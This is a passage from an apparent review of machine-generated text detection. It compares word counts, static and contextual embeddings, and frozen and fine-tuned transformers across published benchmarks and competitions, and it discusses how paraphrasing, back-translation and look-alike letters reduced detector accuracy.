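The BiLSTM missed 644 machine texts, almost the same as TF-IDF's 642, but wrongly flagged only half as many human texts. It was also about fifty times as fast as DistilBERT. This is a good result for a network without pretraining, but it was trained on 85,897 texts, far more than most developers have.

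Amangeldi and colleagues attribute the six-point gap to the BiLSTM's use of context. However, they removed English stopwords from their word-count baseline and describe no such step for the BiLSTM. Some of the gap may therefore come from stopwords such as "the" and "of" rather than from word order. A TF-IDF baseline that keeps stopwords would show how much.

A sequence network may not beat simpler methods. Yadagiri, Teja and colleagues, in *Detecting AI-Generated Text Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* (2025), tested 14 classifiers on HC3-Plus, an extended version of HC3. A CNN had the highest accuracy, 0.85, and an LSTM and a simple recurrent network both scored 0.83. The researchers rank random forests above the two recurrent networks in their discussion but put the recurrent networks second in their conclusion. They also describe both TF-IDF and an unspecified word embedding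 as inputs, so it is unclear what input the CNN used, and the scores can't be credited to static vectors.

Pretrained vectors are most attractive when labelled texts are scarce. Stuhlinger and Winkler chose Word2Vec vectors trained on Wikipedia as a compromise between a large transformer and a network trained from scratch. They had fewer than 4,000 training texts for the task of finding where a text changes from human to machine writing. Adding over 100,000 texts from the human-or-machine task improved the character network significantly but helped the Word2Vec network less, which they attribute to the knowledge already in its pretrained vectors.

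## Contextual transformer embeddings

Unlike Word2Vec or GloVe, a transformer computes a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the surrounding words. This vector is called a contextual embedding. Detectors use contextual embeddings in three ways, and studies often report results without distinguishing them, so a score for "transformer embeddings" is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

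### From tokens to one vector

A transformer splits a text into tokens and gives each one a starting vector that depends on the token and its position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens through a step called attention. The layer turns each token's current vector into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, and token *i* gives token *j* the weight

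αᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer averages the value vectors with these weights, adds the result to the token's own vector and passes the sum through a small network.

Suppose that for "late" in "The bus was late because the road was icy", *q* · *k* / √*d* is 2 for "bus", 1 for "icy" and 0 for "road", ignoring the other words. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the new information in the vector for "late" comes from "bus". Swapping "bus" and "road" in the sentence would give "late" a different vector.

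BERT and RoBERTa are encoders trained to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Generative models such as Llama and Qwen are trained to predict the next token, so each token's embedding can draw only on that token and earlier ones.

A classifier needs one vector per text, and there are three common ways to get it:

- The CLS token is a marker that BERT's software puts in front of every text. It has no meaning of its own, so its final vector can serve as a summary.
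- Mean pooling averages the final vectors of all tokens, as with static vectors.
- Last-token pooling takes the vector of the last token. It suits generative models, where only the last token can draw on the whole text.

*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes mean pooling and the CLS vector as the usual choices for BERT. Neither works well for comparing meanings unless BERT is trained further. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) compared similarity scores with human ratings and found an average correlation of 0.55 for mean pooling and 0.29 for CLS. Averaged GloVe vectors scored higher than both. But *SBERT-WK* (2020) found CLS more suitable for some classification tasks, so a ranking based on similarity may not hold for detection.

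Many encoders accept only 512 tokens. For longer texts, a developer can cut off the rest or split the text into chunks and average the chunk vectors. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for representations of writing style, found that this choice changed which encoder came first in a multilingual authorship test.

### Frozen, fine-tuned or generative

The simplest approach keeps the encoder frozen. The developer runs each text through it once, saves the vectors and trains a classifier, such as logistic regression, on them. The classifier can use only the information already in those vectors.

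Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer to the transformer and continues training the whole network on texts labelled "human" or "machine". Each error changes weights throughout the network, so the vectors adapt to the task.

In the third use, the developer takes vectors from a generative model instead of an encoder. The developer can freeze or fine-tune either kind of model, so a fair comparison of freezing and fine-tuning has to use the same network for both.

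Sentence encoders such as Sentence-BERT have already had extra training to compare meanings. Detection studies usually keep them frozen.

### Wei's comparison on SemEval-2024

Wei (2024), in *Team AT at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, compared static vectors, a frozen sentence encoder and a fine-tuned encoder on the same English texts. The training set had 63,351 human and 56,406 machine texts. Wei estimated accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating until every text has been tested. The organisers' official test set had 34,272 texts.

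All representations except RoBERTa went into a small neural network as fixed vectors. The "5-gram embeddings" are word vectors from a network that Wei trained to predict the next word from the five before it, so they don't involve counting n-grams. The last column shows results for a second task, identifying a text's source as a human or one of five generators.

| Representation | Cross-validation, % | Official test, % | Six-way task, official test, % |
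|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 79.7 | 62.1 | 34.6 |
| Trained 5-gram embeddings | 82.1 | 61.4 | 33.9 |
| Sentence-BERT | 84.1 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Sentence-BERT with GloVe | 85.4 | 68.1 | 38.9 |
| Sentence-BERT with 5-gram embeddings | 86.7 | 67.3 | 38.3 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 93.8 | 73.6 | 48.6 |

Machine texts made up 52.5% of the official test set for the human-or-machine task, so always answering "machine" would score 52.5%. GloVe was less than ten points better than that, and RoBERTa was 21 points better. Every method lost between 17 and 21 points from cross-validation to the official test. (The next section explains such drops.)

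Wei takes RoBERTa's lead as evidence that contextual embeddings are better than static ones. But RoBERTa was the only representation that Wei fine-tuned, so its lead over GloVe combines the benefits of context and fine-tuning. Comparing Sentence-BERT with GloVe is a better test of context, because Wei fine-tuned neither. Sentence-BERT scored 4.2 points higher on the official test, but this gap may overstate its advantage, because Wei weighted the GloVe vectors with SIF, which may not suit detection.

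RoBERTa's score depends heavily on how the training went. According to Stuhlinger and Winkler's table, the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 88% on the same test set, about 14 points more than Wei's. That gap is larger than the one between Wei's RoBERTa and GloVe.

Urlana, Saibewar and colleagues (2024) entered the same competition and report the opposite ranking in *TrustAI at SemEval-2024 Task 8*. Their fine-tuned BERT models scored 69.7% to 71.7% on the official test, and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, a RoBERTa model that they fine-tuned further, scored 78.7%. Their best system, at 86.9%, was an ensemble of naive Bayes, a linear classifier and LightGBM, with no fine-tuned transformer. It used TF-IDF n-grams of lengths three to five together with features from spaCy, a language-processing library. On the six-way task, the OpenAI model did better than the ensemble, scoring 83.7% to the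 ensemble's 65.0%.

### Meaning without wording

One explanation for Sentence-BERT's weak showing is that its training removes differences in wording that could help identify machine-generated text. Developers run pairs of texts through the same network and adjust its weights until texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. A perfect sentence encoder would give "The mayor said the road was icy" and "The mayor stated that the road was icy" the same vector, so no classifier could tell them apart. GloVe also gives individual words such as "said" and "stated" similar vectors, but a sentence encoder can do this for whole passages.

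If this is right, fine-tuning should help. The first layer still receives the actual words, so the information enters the network but is lost before the output. Training the network to distinguish human from machine text favors weights that preserve that information.

Wei's experiment didn't test this explanation, but one result weakly supports it. Adding GloVe to Sentence-BERT raised accuracy on the official test by 1.8 points, as one would expect if the word vectors held information about wording that Sentence-BERT had lost. But adding almost any 300 useful features might have had the same effect.

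In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) tested how much of a sentence its vector preserves by training a decoder to rebuild short news sentences from their vectors alone. Sentence-BERT ranked first of nine encoders on ordinary language tasks but seventh at exact reconstruction, behind a plain average of word vectors. The decoder turned one sentence that began "the point is" into one that began "well, i don't know", with a similar meaning but different words. They caution that contextual vectors may simply be harder to decode.

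*Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) compared Sentence-BERT with an encoder trained on comments by five million Reddit users to give texts by the same author similar vectors, whatever their topic. When Reddit texts by people and by language models were plotted, the style encoder's vectors separated the two groups much better than Sentence-BERT's did. Both encoders are transformers, which suggests that the training goal explains the difference, not the architecture. However, the evidence is only a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, and the language models are now several generations old.

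In the broadest test, STEB, Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 representations without fine-tuning any of them for detection. The detection scores appear to come from clustering, in which software groups the vectors without seeing the labels. The score measures how well the groups match the true sources, from 0 for no match to 100 for a perfect match.

| Representation | Detection score |
|---|---|
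| DeBERTa-v3-large | 36.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 24.8 |
| Simple text statistics | 24.1 |
| BERT-large, two versions | 16.6 and 17.5 |
| TF-IDF, four versions | 11.9 to 13.4 |
| Generative models, seven | 8.1 to 12.5 |
| Sentence encoders, nine | 6.0 to 14.3 |

All eight encoders with no training beyond their original pretraining, including BERT, beat all nine sentence encoders. DeBERTa led because part of its pretraining was to spot tokens that another language model had swapped in, which is already a form of machine-text detection. RoBERTa was not trained on this task and still scored well above the sentence encoders.

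Clustering shows only what dominates a vector. If topic accounts for most of the variation, the groups will follow topic, even when a trained classifier could find a smaller difference between human and machine text. STEB's second test is closer to a detector's situation. It trains logistic regression on frozen vectors to predict linguistic features of a text that aren't tied to its subject. Each feature has five equally common values, so guessing would score 20%. The encoders with only their original pretraining scored 52% to 61%, and the sentence encoders scored 43% to 52%. The sentence encoders lost some, but far from all, of the information about form.

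Other results also suggest that a good deal survives. Frozen sentence encoders reached 94% to 97% on the DAIGT V2 essays, even though the researchers had stripped the text beforehand. *Latent Trajectory Discrimination for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) built a detector on the general-purpose text encoders Nomic Embed and Jina Embeddings. With either encoder, accuracy was 97% to 98% on a set of reviews and a set of news texts, and 83% to 84% on RAID. The news score is less impressive than it looks, because the F1 scores imply that only about a tenth of those texts were human. The detector's results count against the explanation only if its encoders were left frozen.

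The evidence supports a weaker version of the explanation, in which training for meaning makes wording harder to recover from the vector but does not erase it. None of these studies tested the part about fine-tuning. A direct test would compare the same encoder before and after sentence training, with each version both frozen and fine-tuned.

### Fine-tuned RoBERTa beside TF-IDF

Fine-tuning gives very high scores when the test texts resemble the training texts, but word counts can too. Zain, Farooqui and Rafi (2025), in *A Multi-Strategy Approach for AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa for a competition with one task on news and another on academic abstracts. Each task had 10,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts. They also trained a linear SVM on the TF-IDF values of 5,000 two-word and three-word phrases. A third system used four small Llama models to measure how predictable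 each token was, and a transformer to classify the results.

| System | News, accuracy % | Abstracts, accuracy % |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, linear SVM | 97.90 | 99.85 |
| Llama predictability features | 99.75 | 99.95 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 99.99 (probably 99.90) | 100.00 |

An accuracy of 99.99% is impossible on 2,000 texts, because a single error lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. RoBERTa's reported precision of 99.80% and recall of 100% imply an accuracy of about 99.90%, or two errors. The SVM made 42 errors on news and three on abstracts.

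On abstracts, the task was too easy to show a difference between the systems. On news, the two-point gap corresponds to a larger difference in how often human writers were wrongly flagged as machine-generated. If half the test texts were human, the SVM's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 25 of 1,000 human articles, while RoBERTa flagged about two. The SVM's features did not include single words, so it might have done better with a fuller set of counts.

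Accuracy can also understate what a fine-tuned encoder has learned. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) fine-tuned several encoders on HC3 and tested them on other texts from the same corpus:

| Fine-tuned encoder | ROC-AUC | Accuracy | Mean score for human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.06 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.27 |

ELECTRA scored the machine text higher in 99.7% of human-machine pairs but labeled only 86.4% of texts correctly. It gave machine texts an average score of almost exactly 1, but it also gave too many human texts high scores. A higher threshold, chosen on validation data, should correct many of these errors. ELECTRA has the lowest accuracy of the three models but a slightly higher ROC-AUC than BERT.

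### Vectors from generative models

A formal report and a chatty blog post continue differently after the same facts, so a model predicts the next token better if it tracks style. Generative models are therefore a plausible source of vectors for detection, despite their low clustering scores in STEB.

Using PAN's 2025 data, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Unibuc*, trained four classifiers on vectors from the last layer of a frozen Qwen3-0.6B, a generative model with 600 million weights. They also fine-tuned the same model and three others with QLoRA, which saves memory by training small added matrices and keeping the original weights fixed. They set aside a fifth of the training data for tuning and tested the finished detectors on PAN's 3,589 validation texts.

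| Model | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, frozen | XGBoost | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, frozen | LightGBM | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, frozen | SVM | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, frozen | Logistic regression | 0.995 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, frozen | Vote of all four | 0.993 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Fine-tuned | 0.978 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fine-tuned | 0.993 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.995 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.997 |

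With the same Qwen3 model, logistic regression on frozen vectors made about 22 errors and fine-tuning made about 32. Marchitan and colleagues reasonably call the two approaches comparable, since a gap of ten texts could easily be due to chance. They favour the vote of four classifiers, but logistic regression alone did slightly better. Most of the remaining errors were fiction by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B that the detector classified as human writing.

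These validation texts were easy. Even Larson's 55 word and punctuation features did well on them, before doing much worse on the competition's test set. Marchitan and colleagues report no official test score for this task, so their result doesn't show whether frozen vectors and fine-tuning would still be level on harder texts. (The next section covers the PAN 2025 ranking.)

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, used harder texts. They ran each text through a frozen Llama-3-8B and took the last token's vector from every layer. They compressed each vector from 4,096 numbers to 100, trained a logistic regression for each layer and averaged the scores. They compared this detector with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks, each with four subsets of 1,500 training and 500 test texts. In the shifted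 test, they trained the detector on one subset and tested it on another from the same benchmark.

These are the ROC-AUC scores, averaged over each benchmark's four subsets:

| Benchmark and what differs between subsets | RoBERTa, same subset | Frozen Llama, same subset | RoBERTa, shifted | Frozen Llama, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL, topic and genre | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.974 |
| MultiSocial, language | 0.860 | 0.939 | 0.764 | 0.895 |
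| RAID, generator | 0.966 | 0.988 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| TSM, writing task | 0.854 | 0.947 | 0.788 | 0.892 |

The frozen model did at least as well on every test. Its lead was largest on MultiSocial's shifted test, where the language changed, and the two were level on the ordinary DetectRL test. TSM covers realistic Wikipedia editing, including extending a human paragraph and changing its style.

These results don't show that freezing is better than fine-tuning, because the frozen model is more than sixty times the size of RoBERTa-base and was trained on far more text. RoBERTa was also fine-tuned only briefly. With 1,500 texts, two passes through the data and 32 texts per step, its weights were updated only about 94 times, compared with 2,500 times in Zain's experiment (see the section on small datasets). Model size doesn't fully explain the frozen model's advantage, however. When Quaremba and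 colleagues replaced Llama with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion weights, ROC-AUC on TSM fell by no more than 0.036 and was still higher than RoBERTa's on all four writing tasks.

Their other tests show which parts of the recipe matter. The changes below are for TSM and give the loss in ROC-AUC compared with the standard detector:

| Change | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average all tokens instead of using the last | 0.019 | 0.155 |
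| Use only the last layer | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| Use only the first layer | 0.316 | 0.431 |

The first layer has barely mixed the tokens, so the last token's vector contains little about the rest of the text. The signal appears within a few layers and remains in later ones. Replacing logistic regression with more complex neural classifiers on a middle layer lowered the scores, so a weighted sum seems to be enough. RoBERTa was ahead on texts of 25 and 50 characters, an exception to the overall pattern.

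Generative models scored near the bottom in STEB's clustering evaluation, also with last-token vectors, but they work well when a classifier is trained on labeled texts. A low clustering score therefore doesn't prove that a representation, including a sentence encoder's, is useless for detection.

The average score from the frozen Llama also rose with the amount of machine editing in a human text, although the classifiers had been trained on only two labels. The team used two thresholds to sort texts into human, machine-edited and machine-generated with 84.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for RoBERTa. The test had only 200 texts, and the team calls it preliminary.

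*SV-Detect* averages the token vectors in each layer of a frozen generative model and measures how closely each average points in a direction associated with machine text. Logistic regression then receives one similarity per layer instead of thousands of numbers. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a generative model with about two billion weights. The fine-tuned model beat a competition's RoBERTa baseline on both familiar and unfamiliar texts.

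### Computing cost

Freezing the network saves computing time mostly during training. The network processes each text once, and the developer can reuse the saved vectors to try any number of classifiers. Fine-tuning for four passes processes each text four times, and on each pass, computing the weight changes takes roughly twice as long as computing the output. Fine-tuning therefore takes about twelve times as much computation on the same network.

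Few of the studies give timings. Quaremba and colleagues needed one to three minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, to extract the vectors, train the classifiers and label the test texts for one subset. Marchitan and colleagues used a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, for everything. They say that the classical classifiers trained faster than fine-tuning, but give no times. Zain and colleagues give no times either, and say only that RoBERTa labels texts efficiently and that running four Llama models is slower.

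Freezing the network doesn't reduce computation once the detector is in use, because every new text still has to go through the whole network. Training a classifier on a frozen Llama-3-8B is quick, but running it takes far more computation per text than running a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Both need much more computation than word counts. In Amangeldi's test, even DistilBERT, a small encoder, took thousands of times as long as TF-IDF with logistic regression to label the same texts.

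## Accuracy on new topics, new generators and disguised text

Most of the scores above 95% in the earlier sections were measured on test texts that closely resemble the training texts. In practice, a detector also has to handle other topics and genres, output from newer language models, and text disguised to avoid detection. Accuracy usually falls on such texts. It fell by 17 to 21 points for every method Wei tried on the SemEval-2024 data. How far it falls depends on the representation, but the choice of training texts can matter just as much.

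### What each kind of shift changes

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test texts. From the way each representation works, one can predict which shifts will damage it most:

| Shift | What changes | Features most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Names and subject words | Word counts, longer character n-grams, sentence vectors |
| Genre | Sentence length, dialogue, formality | Simple text statistics, punctuation n-grams, common words |
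| Generator | Favourite words and phrases | Word counts, encoders fine-tuned on one generator |
| Length | How much text there is to count | Word counts, type-token ratio, compressed size |
| Paraphrase, or a prompt for another style | Word choice and sentence structure | Word counts, fine-tuned encoders |
| Look-alike letters | Character codes | Word counts, character n-grams, transformer tokens |

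Some features mostly disappear in a new kind of text, as the words "told" and "Wednesday" would if a detector trained on news were given essays. Other features, such as sentence length, are still present but no longer distinguish human from machine-generated text.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* gives figures for both problems, from the reasoning-trace task mentioned in the first section. All the training texts were about mathematics, while 84% of the test texts came from other fields, mostly business. The feature for the phrase "Final Answer:" took a value other than its default in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts.

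Condrey recommends features that have a value in any text, such as the share of words that occur only once, but such features can still be uninformative. Adding seven measures of vocabulary richness raised macro F1 by 0.172 on validation texts but by only 0.009, to 0.690, on the test set. Condrey's best system, which scored 0.850, used two Claude models to classify each text and used the features only when the models disagreed.

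Scores for short texts are much noisier. If a model uses "significant" once every 200 words on average, independently of the other words, the word will appear in over 99% of its 1,000-word texts but only 22% of its 50-word texts. When a short text does contain it, length normalisation exaggerates its importance. In a text of 50 different words with equal IDF, each word has a value of 0.14, compared with 0.05 in a text of 400 different words. Bevendorff and colleagues report that most disguises had little effect in 2024, and that drastic cuts in length were the main exception.

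### PAN 2025: fourteen generators, one text at a time

PAN's 2025 competition tested several shifts at once. Entrants trained their detectors on 9,101 human texts and 14,606 machine texts from 14 generators, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The test set included the o1 texts and disguised machine texts mentioned in the first section, as well as texts by volunteers who described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their own style.

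The table shows some of the 24 entries and the three baselines, one of which was a linear SVM on the top 1,000 TF-IDF n-grams of lengths one to four. The mean is the average of PAN's five measures.

| Rank | Detector | Mean | ROC-AUC | Human texts flagged, % | Machine texts missed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | Graph network on sentence structure | 0.929 | 0.939 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
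| 3 | Fine-tuned Qwen and ModernBERT | 0.928 | 0.962 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.899 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| – | TF-IDF, linear SVM | 0.922 | 0.963 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 11 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa, another team | 0.914 | 0.897 | 0.5 | 12.9 |
| – | Binoculars | 0.863 | 0.827 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
| – | PPMd compression | 0.790 | 0.644 | 79.7 | 13.7 |

The winner was far ahead, but the entries from second to tenth place, including the SVM, were within 0.013 of one another. Ten teams relied mainly on fine-tuned encoders. Five scored between 0.922 and 0.928, and the other five scored below the SVM, including one that labelled every text as machine-written (see the next section). Marchitan's team, whose detectors had reached an F1 of 0.99 on the validation texts, came tenth with 0.916.

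Despite the similar means, the SVM flagged 10.6% of human texts, while the third-placed entry flagged 0.5% and missed only slightly more machine texts. This difference matters to users, but part of it comes from the choice of threshold. The SVM had the highest ROC-AUC after the winner, so a stricter threshold should reduce its false positives but miss more machine texts. Comparing ROC-AUC is a little unfair to its rivals, though. Each DeBERTa entry's Brier score equals its C@1 score, which suggests that both entries output only 0 or 1. Such outputs leave many texts tied, which usually lowers ROC-AUC.

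Bevendorff and colleagues count eight entries that beat the SVM baseline, but the eighth matches it on all eight published figures and has no accompanying paper, so it is probably the baseline resubmitted.

The organisers also corrected a calculation error that had lowered every team's score in an earlier draft. The test scores given in the section on character n-grams, 0.814 for Larson's detector and 0.856 for the SVM, presumably date from before the correction. Larson's final score is 0.885 and the SVM's is 0.922. Larson's detector flagged 23% of human texts, not a third.

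The organisers' descriptions don't make clear whether the SVM counted words or characters. The competition's web page, PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), calls it a bag-of-words model, which suggests it counted words. But the page also calls PPMd a bag-of-words model, and PPMd reads characters.

The SVM's validation score of 0.978 is also doubtful. Bevendorff and colleagues write that its n-grams came "from the validation set", and the confusion matrix on PAN's page covers all 3,589 validation texts. If the organisers trained the SVM on those texts, the 0.978 only shows how well it fits its training data, and the SVM reached 0.922 on the test set with less than a sixth as many training texts as the entrants had. The phrase could instead mean that only the vocabulary came from the validation set, or it could be a mistake for "training set". In any of these cases, the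 test score is more reliable.

### Which disguises worked

DIPPER, a program that paraphrases text, was the most effective disguise. It often produced long runs of spaces and punctuation, and sometimes nothing but random tokens, so some of the texts the detectors missed would not have fooled a reader.

Asking the model to write like a seven-year-old came second and avoided detection in most cases, probably because a child's story is unlikely to use words like "significant" and "emphasized". Asking for subject-object-verb word order had a moderate effect. Alliteration, unrelated words in the prompt and a higher temperature (which makes word choice more random) made no significant difference.

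The three effective disguises fooled the ten best detectors more often than they fooled the field as a whole, which Bevendorff and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. Human disguises had little effect because the volunteers had tried to hide their personal style rather than write like a machine, and the detectors still classified their essays as human.

Participants in ELOQUENT, a partner competition, wrote machine texts specifically to fool PAN's detectors. Each submission had 22 texts. The table shows the share that detectors missed, averaged over all of them:

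| Method | Generator | Missed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Hindi and back, second version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 |
| Translation into another language and back | Qwen3-8B | 60.9 |
| GPT-2 text | GPT-2 | 46.5 |
| Look-alike letters | Qwen3-8B | 42.8 |
| Translation into Hindi and back, first version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.6 |
| Writing as an invented person | Qwen3-8B | 8.1 |

The detectors mistook GPT-2's text for human writing nearly half the time. They had been trained on chatbot text, which has patterns that GPT-2's text lacks. So text from an unfamiliar generator can be hard to detect even if the generator is old and weak.

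The detectors also flagged an average of 15% of ELOQUENT's 22 human texts. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but those two could account for at most 9 of the 15 percentage points.

Lorenz's word-count detectors never fell below 0.83 on disguised texts in 2024, but the pair format helped them.

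### Is text by o1 harder to detect?

The organisers have published conflicting results on how hard o1's texts are to detect for detectors trained only on other models. Their research on attribution and verification, published as *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, found these texts much harder to detect, so they kept o1 out of the 2025 training data. In the competition, however, o1 posed no particular difficulty, even for the TF-IDF SVM, which they describe as identical to the detector in their earlier experiments.

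They suggest that GPT-4.5 texts in the training data may have helped, or that 300 o1 texts were too few for a reliable result. The training data probably included texts from o3-mini, a closely related OpenAI model, since the organisers named only o1 and o1-mini as held back. Of the 300 o1 texts, 200 were fiction, the genre in which the test texts most resembled the training texts.

Both findings could be correct, because a new model may be easy to detect when the training data include texts from related models and the genre is familiar, and hard to detect otherwise. Testing this would require training the same SVM with and without texts from the other OpenAI models and comparing the results on the same o1 texts.

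### What the winner did differently

The winning detector was a Qwen3-14B model fine-tuned with QLoRA (Macko, 2025, *mdok of KInIT*). Several other teams also fine-tuned language models, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain its lead.

Macko swapped some letters for look-alikes in a small portion of the training texts. Earlier work by Macko's group found that training on disguised texts also improved detection on new kinds of text. This may be because swapped letters break up familiar tokens, which keeps the network from relying too much on a few telltale words. Macko doesn't mention restricting the swaps to machine texts. If human texts had them too, that would avoid the risk, described in the section on character n-grams, of the detector learning that a Cyrillic letter means "machine".

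The other difference was how Macko chose the model. On PAN's validation texts, every fine-tuned candidate was nearly perfect, so the scores gave no basis for choosing. Macko therefore compared them on MIX2k, a collection of about 2,000 texts from 18 other datasets, covering 75 generators and seven languages. MIX2k also determined which saved version of the final model to keep. The table gives C@1, which equals accuracy if a detector never abstains:

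| Detector | PAN validation | MIX2k |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, linear SVM | 0.984 | 0.550 |
| PPMd compression | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| Binoculars | 0.844 | 0.644 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 0.999 | 0.571 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.572 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B | 0.999 | 0.592 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | 0.999 | 0.648 |
| Final detector | 0.998 | 0.700 |

The final detector's validation score is a poor measure of its accuracy on new text, because Macko also trained it on the validation texts. Its MIX2k score is somewhat inflated too, because Macko used MIX2k to select it.

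All the trained detectors did badly on MIX2k, but they made different errors. Judging by its scores, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B missed about 82% of machine texts and flagged only 3% of human ones. The SVM was close to guessing and flagged roughly half of the human texts. Its score on PAN's mean of five measures fell from 0.978 to 0.582. Some of that drop must come from the language, since a vocabulary of English n-grams is of little use in most other languages.

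Even the winning detector flagged about 21% of human texts as machine-generated and missed about 39% of machine texts on MIX2k, by the same calculation. On PAN's test set, those figures were 0.6% and 1.8%. The detector also missed 42% of texts paraphrased with DIPPER, but no other disguise affected it.

Macko didn't test the look-alike letters and the outside data separately. The model was also large, at 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how much each of the three factors contributed to the win.

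### New topics in familiar corpora

The study by Amangeldi and colleagues, described in the section on static vectors, isolates the effect of topic better than PAN does. Its training texts came from five sources, including Reddit answers and essays about distance learning, and its test texts covered seven other topics. TF-IDF with logistic regression was 99.2% accurate on the training texts and 82.9% on the new topics.

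That 82.9% is less impressive than it looks, because 73% of the test texts were human and a detector that always answered "human" would have scored 73%. The class mix also affects the ranking. Averaging the accuracy on human texts and the accuracy on machine texts gives each class equal weight:

| Detector | Accuracy, % | Average of the two classes, % |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 82.9 | 82.6 |
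| Learned word vectors, BiLSTM | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 88.1 | 89.5 |

DistilBERT overtook the BiLSTM because it missed fewer machine texts. It beat TF-IDF by about seven points, but part of that lead may come from the TF-IDF baseline leaving out stopwords, which appear in texts on any topic and should have remained useful when the topic changed.

Accuracy also depends on which topics are in the test set. DistilBERT scored about 95% on the validation set and 88% on the test set, although both consisted of topics missing from training. This seven-point gap is as large as DistilBERT's lead over TF-IDF. Repeating the experiment with several divisions of the topics would show which differences are stable.

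### Training on one corpus and testing on another

*Detecting the Machine* goes further by changing the whole corpus. Besides HC3, it uses a corpus called ELI5, which pairs answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with answers by Mistral-7B. Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of its own, so that detectors couldn't rely on length. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

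| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text statistics, random forest | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
| Over 60 statistics, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| Learned word vectors, CNN | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |

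XGBoost and the CNN match RoBERTa within a single corpus but fall well behind it on the other corpus. Pretraining evidently helped RoBERTa here, but not every encoder, since DeBERTa was close to XGBoost. The larger set of statistics also includes each sentence's predictability under GPT-2, so it isn't a purely stylistic representation. The benchmark has no TF-IDF detector. The CNN is the closest to one, because its filters respond to phrases of two to five tokens.

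At the usual threshold, even RoBERTa was only 79.7% accurate when moved from HC3 to ELI5, despite a ROC-AUC of 0.974. It recognised nearly all machine texts but also flagged about 40% of human answers. XGBoost and the CNN tended to miss machine texts instead, giving them average scores of only 0.50 and 0.53.

Baidya and colleagues blame the change of domain more than the change of generator. They tested the HC3-trained encoders on answers from five other models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. On HC3 questions, RoBERTa's ROC-AUC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. On ELI5 questions, it fell to 0.858 for the smallest Qwen model, and DeBERTa scored only 0.50 to 0.61 across the five models.

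But 69% of the HC3 pairs also come from "Explain Like I'm Five", so a new subject or genre is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The two corpora may differ in how their makers selected or formatted the human answers, but the benchmark didn't test this.

Text similar to the training generator's could also be hard to detect. The Qwen models' texts were closest to ChatGPT's in one encoder's vectors, yet they caused some of the largest drops. Overall, a generator's distance from ChatGPT was only weakly related to how hard its text was to detect, and only one of six correlations was statistically significant.

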